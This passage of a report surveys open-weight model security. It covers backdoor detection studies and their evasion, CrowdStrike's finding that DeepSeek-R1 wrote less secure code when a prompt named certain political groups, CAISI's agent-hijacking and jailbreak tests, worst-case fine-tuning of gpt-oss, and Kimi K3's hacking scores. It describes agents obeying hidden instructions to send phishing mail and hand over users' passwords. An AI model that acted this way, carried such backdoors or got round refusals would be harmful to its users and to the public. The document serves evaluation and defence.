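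*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors switch off refusals, and others turn the model's tone negative or make it label harmful requests as safe. Models in one group have no trigger word and disparage a famous person whenever that person comes up. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

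Three methods that search for a trigger by adjusting a prompt step by step never found the real one. Instead they found *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying candidate words one at a time worked much better, and identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included the real trigger in the list of about 24,000 candidates, so the test does not show that this method can find an unlisted trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although they think a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

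Testing is easier when the suspect model is a modified copy of a public one, as many of the files on a hub are, because the tester can look for what has changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Their best method turns the differences in weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that described the backdoor.

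But they scored the method with words chosen in advance, while a real tester would have to spot the telling word in the list. Some apparent detections also showed up in harmless copies they had trained on the same prompts. An attacker who knows the methods can prepare for them. One evasion defeated the methods that compare the models' behaviour on ordinary text, another defeated those that compare weights, and no method withstood both. Petrowitsch and colleagues also accept that in principle somebody could make a backdoor that no detector can find.

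Nearly all this work uses models far smaller than the ones businesses most want to run. One exception is a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Contestants got the full weights and a way to read the models' internal activity. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon lists sending the models random prompts among the things that "didn't quite work".

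Most buyers would have fewer tools than the contestants did. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that somebody who downloads a model typically can't inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals, and can only ask the model questions and read its answers. If that is right, a careful hospital or small company can at most rule out crude tampering. It would need a specialist for anything more, and the specialist could still miss a well-made backdoor.

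### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

Backdoor researchers usually plant a fault and then see whether they can find it. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike instead tested a model that people were already using, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released as open weights that January.

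The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and told each model whom the code was for, in phrases such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They used 121 variations, including one with no such phrase, and sent every prompt five times, so each model produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model graded the security of the code. A human checked 85 of the grades and found about 91% of them correct.

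R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each variation had 250 answers. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost always accepted. In some of these cases, it drew up a detailed plan before refusing.

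CrowdStrike describes the Tibetan result as an increase of almost 50%, which is about eight percentage points. Comparing this many variations will produce some large gaps by chance, so the pattern across several sensitive groups is better evidence than the size of any one gap. The grader's mistakes would matter only if they were more frequent for some groups than for others.

CrowdStrike said it could not determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training meant to satisfy those rules may have taught R1 to associate the groups with bad things, which may then have affected its code. This would be a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow matter makes it behave badly in others. Unfamiliarity might also play a part, since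 programmers seldom mention Tibet in coding requests. Repeating the test with equally obscure but politically harmless places would help to separate these explanations.

Some of the faults would make poor sabotage. One program for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid code, so it would probably have failed before anyone could exploit it. In another trial, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrator's page public, which a customer could discover in minutes. But a careful saboteur might want flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. The test shows a risk for certain customers, but it can't establish what anyone at DeepSeek intended.

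CrowdStrike found a similar and often stronger bias in a smaller model built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers. Anyone applying a rule based on the developer's country would have to decide whether that model was Chinese or American. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* summarises a later test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of the four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. That makes R1 look less like an isolated case, but does not show whether anyone trained the models to do this.

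### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. To test for agent hijacking, it gives an AI agent an ordinary office task, hides hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents the agent will read, and counts how often the agent obeys them. It tests safeguards with harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and measures censorship by how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points.

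The table gives the results of three evaluations. The DeepSeek figures come from CAISI's 2025 report, as quoted by the Manhattan Institute, and the figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking come from CAISI's December 2025 summary. The last column draws on CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| | DeepSeek models | Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | On average 12 times as likely as with GPT-5 or Opus 4 | No result in the summary | No successful hijack with public attacks; tailored attacks took longer than with other open-weight models, but less time than with closed American ones |
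| Jailbreaks | The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models | No result in the summary | Moderately resistant; jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed |
| Censorship | Four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic | Not tested |
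| Main comparison models | GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3-Next-80B for censorship | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 |

The hijacking results matter most to a model's users. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, DeepSeek agents were more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow hostile instructions to send phishing emails, run malware and hand over the user's login details. Users can lose their passwords this way even if DeepSeek didn't intend it.

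OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, and it resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same evaluation, so publishing the weights does not explain the DeepSeek models' weakness. The Manhattan Institute infers that making models easy to jailbreak is "perhaps a deliberate decision" by China. But a company that spent little on safety training would probably get the same results, and the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 has done better.

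CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. A buyer who tried the model only in English would have missed most of this censorship. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. The rest of the summary covers the model's abilities, which CAISI judged only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1's.

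### GLM-5.2 and the limits of fixed tests

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to design new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one hostile task and one way of delivering the instructions, so the ranking could change with other tasks.

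GLM-5.2's safeguards against harmful requests were weaker. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

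CAISI ran the American models with their developers' usual filters and GLM-5.2 with none, as a customer would who downloaded it and added nothing, so the comparison covered filters as well as models. This is a reasonable way to compare what people get, but it does not show how GLM-5.2 would do on a host with good filters.

A government agency that tests foreign rivals of American companies may have a motive to find fault. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives some reassurance because it includes favourable findings that the model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models and that jailbreaks often backfired. Resistance to hijacking would also have helped Hugging Face, which had to feed GLM-5.2 material left behind by an attacker.

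Still, resisting known attacks is a low standard. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an earlier experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models that best resisted hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks for that model, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. In a set of five hostile tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

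In a later public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI reports that they succeeded at least once against every model, so buyers cannot get complete protection from hijacking by choosing the right developer.

The choice of model still matters, because attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was rarely true. People using a less resistant model are therefore also exposed to attacks made for more resistant ones. This supports keeping resistant models available, but it does not show that they have to come from a particular country.

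### Weak safeguards, political bias and sabotage

These findings are evidence of different problems, though reports about Chinese models often list them all together as security risks. A model that is easy to jailbreak mainly makes misuse easier, which can harm the buyer if the buyer offers the model to the public, for example as a shop's chatbot. A model that is easy to hijack endangers the buyer directly.

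Political bias is closer to deliberate conduct by the developer. Chinese rules require it, and CAISI can measure it by asking the same questions in several languages. It can mislead people who use the model to learn about Taiwan, but will hardly matter to those who use it to sort invoices. CrowdStrike's result is troubling because political bias appeared to affect work unrelated to politics.

Sabotage would mean someone trained the model to harm its users. Convincing evidence might be a trigger that reliably sets off a damaging action in the model but not in a clean version of it, or training files that show how someone planted the trigger. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more open weights and presents Chinese models as a danger, says there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any Chinese model.

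Given how much the detectors miss, that is only weak reassurance, and it would be equally weak for an American model that nobody had caught misbehaving. In nearly all the detection experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results measure how often a tool finds a backdoor, not how often real models contain one. For backdoors, the worked example's chance of compromise for unverified models, p_u, is still a guess. For hijacking, researchers have measured a difference between models, but it doesn't closely match the division between trusted and unverified developers.

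### What a tester can do with the weights

CrowdStrike and CAISI both ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on servers they controlled. CrowdStrike did this to exclude any filters that DeepSeek might have put around its own service, which let it tell that the refusals to write code for Falun Gong came from the weights. CAISI warns that the same tests might give different results on a service run by the developer or another host.

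Someone testing a hosted model can only send requests and examine the replies, and a dishonest host could recognise the tester's account and route that account's requests to a cleaner version of the model. With a downloaded model, the tester can repeat an experiment years later, and other people can check it without asking the developer's permission. Microsoft's scanner and the comparisons with an original model need the weights, as do probes, which read internal activity that an ordinary hosted service doesn't reveal.

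A host can give testers it trusts more access than this. CAISI tested the capabilities of versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the outer filters switched off. A host could in principle also give chosen testers access to the weights, but other researchers would then have to trust those testers. Customers would also need some assurance that they are using the version the testers examined.

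A tester with a model's weights and complete training data might still miss a backdoor. Souly and colleagues mention a technique that teaches a model to respond to a prompt that never appears in its training text.

Public weights let people share the work of testing. A clinic that cannot run a backdoor scanner can use a laboratory's results if its file has the same fingerprint as the file the laboratory tested. If someone fine-tunes the clinic's copy, the fingerprint will change and the tests must be repeated.

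## Tests of how far released models can be misused

A clinic can rely on a laboratory's tests of an open-weight model if both use the same file, but an attacker has no reason to leave that file unchanged. To show how far people could misuse the model, tests must therefore cover copies altered for misuse as well as the version the developer published.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, observe that developers of other open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Their results with OpenAI's gpt-oss show that refusal rates can reveal little about the harm a model could do. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version the researchers had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible scored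 higher than their estimate of about 20% for human experts.

Attackers might fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, which exposes what it can already do, or to train it in a field such as hacking, which may add new abilities but takes more data and expertise. The result depends on the attacker's skill and money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that testers should specify, before they begin, the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test showing that a student with a laptop couldn't make a model dangerous is weak evidence about what a government laboratory could do.

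Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. Since nobody can recall published weights, testers have to find any danger before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company tested a nearly finished version of the larger model. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could gather specialist data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

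OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. A model rated High in biology can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

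The researchers trained one copy simply to comply with harmful requests. It almost never refused afterwards, and it kept its general abilities. To make the model better at biology, they trained it on questions from the field, on finding mistakes planted in laboratory protocols, and on searching the web. To make it better at hacking, they used 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

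In biology, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of its hosted model o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though on some tests the difference was within the margin of error. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

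The extra training made much less difference in hacking. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error, and it scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints, including o3. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches. Removing refusals could not help, because gpt-oss had never refused in these tests. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be feasible for somebody searching for flaws in code on their own computer, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

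OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI based its decision on "a moving target" and on internal frameworks, without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests. Those releases raised the baseline for the next developer trying to show that its model added little.

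This objection is strong against OpenAI's second question, which compares gpt-oss with whatever other companies had published by mid-2025. It is weaker against the first, because High is meant to be a fixed level of danger. But OpenAI defined that level and judged whether its own model had reached it. SecureBio provided useful outside evidence by helping with some of the tests, but it had no veto. Wallace and colleagues also worry that small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

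The researchers acknowledge another flaw in the comparison. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals. This probably exaggerated the risk that gpt-oss added, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more believable. It also means the tests did not show how dangerous a fine-tuned DeepSeek or Kimi model already was.

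### Safeguards meant to survive release

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology by roughly halving the text it used from several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, trained without that reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once the researchers had removed the refusals from both.

The idea behind the reduction is still sound. A model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge, so a little fine-tuning can get it to share that knowledge again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in their original training, and that this knowledge is very hard to remove afterwards.

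Several research groups have tried *tamper-resistant training*, which prepares a finished model to withstand harmful fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo these defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. (Each step adjusts the model's weights after processing a small batch of text.) One method, TAR, also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks in earlier tests. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR themselves, partly because it was expensive and difficult to run.

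The researchers instead tried filtering the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing documents about biology that could help with weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to find these documents. In one version, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. The stricter version, which had no such review, removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

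The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because a model could score 46% on the original set by always picking the longest answer.

The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Businesses that adapt a filtered model to their own work are therefore less likely to remove the safeguard by accident.

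Filtering did not stop a model from using information it was given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and preceded each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking answered badly, as intended, so the researchers combined the two defences. The combination still failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This failure may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the passage could read it without a model. But a novice might not understand the passage, or know which of a hundred passages to trust.

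Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove.

The researchers admit that 300 million tokens is not much for an attack. Theirs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone who could run it could run it for longer. They think the main obstacle would be collecting good material, since the harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That would stop many amateurs, but not a state with its own biologists. Their models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights, and had not been trained as chatbots or agents.

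Later experiments have tried to make filtering harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the missing knowledge as after *unlearning*, in which a developer trains a finished model to forget something. Removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as good as unlearning, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found over other defences. The two teams used different models, measures of success and defences for comparison, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide.

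*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the capabilities that filtering had removed. If this trend continues at the size of K3, results from small models may overstate how well filtering would work on it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering the training data by adding steps to the original training that suppressed unwanted knowledge. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To make a one-billion-weight model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made models worse at predicting text the developer wanted them to handle, though this trade-off improved with model size. A developer who used this method on dangerous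 biology would have to avoid also suppressing the medical knowledge that hospitals need.

Defences against tampering with open-weight models are hard to rank because each team chooses its own attacks and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis in the field and offers a common test. The test covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, and tunes each attack's settings to each model, as a determined attacker would.

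### Kimi K3's hacking ability

Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests.

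ExploitBench, made at Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. It scores a model by how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code, to making it crash, to running the attacker's own program, which is the most serious result.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the steps include exploring the network, then stealing login details, moving between machines and finally taking data out. The later steps require more work and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

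The table combines the agencies' results with the leading models' ExploitBench average from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws through which the model ran its own program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

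K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, but clearly worse than the leading American models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it initial access.

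The simulated network had no defenders, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the network's designers had made sure that a route to the end existed. A real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack. But many small companies don't have such a team, and an attacker who can try hundreds of companies doesn't need the model to succeed every time.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network. For the comparison, the agencies switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore get more practical help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

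The results are best read as a minimum for what K3 can do. The agencies tested the model before the weights were public and report no attempt to fine-tune it for hacking. They called the assessment preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to some of their tests. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that fine-tuning might not add much, but gpt-oss was a much weaker model, so the same may not hold for K3.

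The Decoder suggests why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as American officials allege and Moonshot denies, K3 would have learned little about advanced attacks because Anthropic's filters block those questions. This would be an unexpected benefit of safeguards on hosted models. However, the scores would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into teaching K3 to hack.

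### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers express such a gap as time by finding the closed model with the same score and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed models on average since January. The average gap was eight points on the index it used, which combines many tests of general ability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

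AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated network called "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

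AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing, but more recent evidence is less clear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months on hacking for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index in October 2026. This doesn't prove that the gap has widened, because the two organisations use different tests. But AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that it tested in April.

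The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. A software company can use the best closed model to search its own code for flaws and repair them before a similar open-weight model, with removable safeguards, is available to everyone. This works only if the company has access to the closed model and finishes the repairs in time. A hospital with ten-year-old software might not finish them in seven months, even with the best model.

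Security fixes can temporarily help attackers. When developers publish the code for a fix before users have received the update, anyone can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A lag of several months does not help here, because an open-weight model can already write these attacks. Defenders need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

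Low prices make repeated attempts easier. AISI estimated that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

The estimates also suggest that if one developer withheld its weights while others kept publishing at the same pace, an equally capable open-weight model would probably appear within about half a year. That delay would be short, but it could be valuable if defenders used it.

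### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology tests for AI models mostly consist of written questions, which don't measure whether a model can help someone grow cells or keep a sample clean. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help people do this physical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

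The participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI models, four of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the group without them (6.6%).

That difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people less successful, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

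The individual tasks give some evidence of modest help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the other group. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI models also tended to get further before they failed.

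The models' mistakes and the participants' inexperience both seem to have limited the benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble spotting these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

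Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Most of the models in the trial came out before July 2025, and GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer tools for biology make fewer of the errors that held the participants back, and novices may also get better at using AI. The trial did not cover experts, who can spot bad answers and ask better questions. It also did not include a model fine-tuned for biology, like the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned.

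The trial's participants used hosted models. Open-weight models generally lag hosted ones by about four months, so the best open-weight models of early 2026 had already surpassed most of those used in the trial. A real attempt would be harder than the trial's figures suggest, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

Better scores on written tests can't show whether newer models would help novices more, either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. But the models in the trial had also done well on written biology tests, and access to them did not lead to many more novices completing the work. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with 2026 models, including a fine-tuned open-weight one, and enough participants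 to detect a modest effect.

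## Which models people use, and what they do when access is lost

The researchers chose the models in the laboratory trial, but elsewhere people choose their own. According to the substitution argument, some will settle for an unverified model if they can't get a good one from a trusted developer. Market data can show how readily people switch models and which ones they switch to, but analysts usually sort models by the developer's country rather than by whether anyone has checked them. A figure for "Chinese models" therefore covers both GLM-5.2, which CAISI has tested, and models that hardly anyone has examined.

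### Chinese and American shares

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models. Chinese developers overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

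The table lists these downloads alongside figures for hosted models and apps. The OpenRouter request figures come from Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). The last two rows come from UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
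| Downloads of language models from Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Requests on OpenRouter | 5–11 October 2026 | 48% | 40% (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only) |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Latest week as of 3 December 2026 | 73% | 19% |
| Downloads of AI apps | Third quarter of 2026 | At most 19% | 81% |

Sources give different figures for token shares on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that leading Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. This is 53%, well below the 73% in the table.

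OpenRouter and the app stores differ because they serve different users. OpenRouter's customers are developers, who can compare prices and whose programs may send millions of requests. Most other people use a company's app, and most of those apps run American models. Someone who only wants to chat with an assistant on their phone is unlikely to look for unverified weights while the app works, so the substitution argument is more relevant to developers and to businesses that run their own models.

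### Why downloads and tokens are not users

Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Download counts can therefore overstate use, as when a software company's automatic tests fetch the same model every night, or understate it, as when a bank downloads a model once and lets 10,000 employees use it. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but found that the other available measures of use followed the same trends.

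The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own report, says that models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in the hub's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers that search software can compare, and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months. Download totals therefore show very little about who uses a large model like Kimi K3.

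Download counts in press reports can be less certain than they look. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* traced the claim to an emailed statement from Alibaba. Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads that year, about a third fewer. Downloads from Alibaba's own distribution site, ModelScope, may explain part of the gap. Both figures are far above Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million.

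Another widely repeated figure, that open-weight models handle 54% of tokens, covers a single day, 25 August, on Vercel's AI Gateway, which passes requests from other companies' applications to many models. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took the figure from the news agency Xinhua. The share had reached a record 62% three days earlier. On 24 June it was 28.4%, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

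Vercel's monthly report for July, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), puts the open-weight share at 36% of tokens but under 9% of spending. It counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, so it leaves out gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, and copies of Kimi that other companies host. Depending on what is counted, almost any share between 9% and 62% could be accurate for the same summer.

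A few heavy users can also produce a large share of the tokens. DeepSeek handled a quarter of Vercel's tokens in July, but Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026), which cover mid-August to mid-November, show no DeepSeek model in the top ten by number of customer teams. Neither Vercel's data nor OpenRouter's includes businesses that buy directly from Anthropic or run K3 in their own data centre.

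### Price and quality

In October 2026, DeepSeek charged as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, according to Dong-A Ilbo. OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, about 13 times as much, and Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 27 times as much.

The best open-weight models are not that cheap. Vercel found that customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek's models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts September's best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on an index of general ability, at 60% of the price. Customers who want nearly the best quality therefore save much less than those who only need a model to sort emails.

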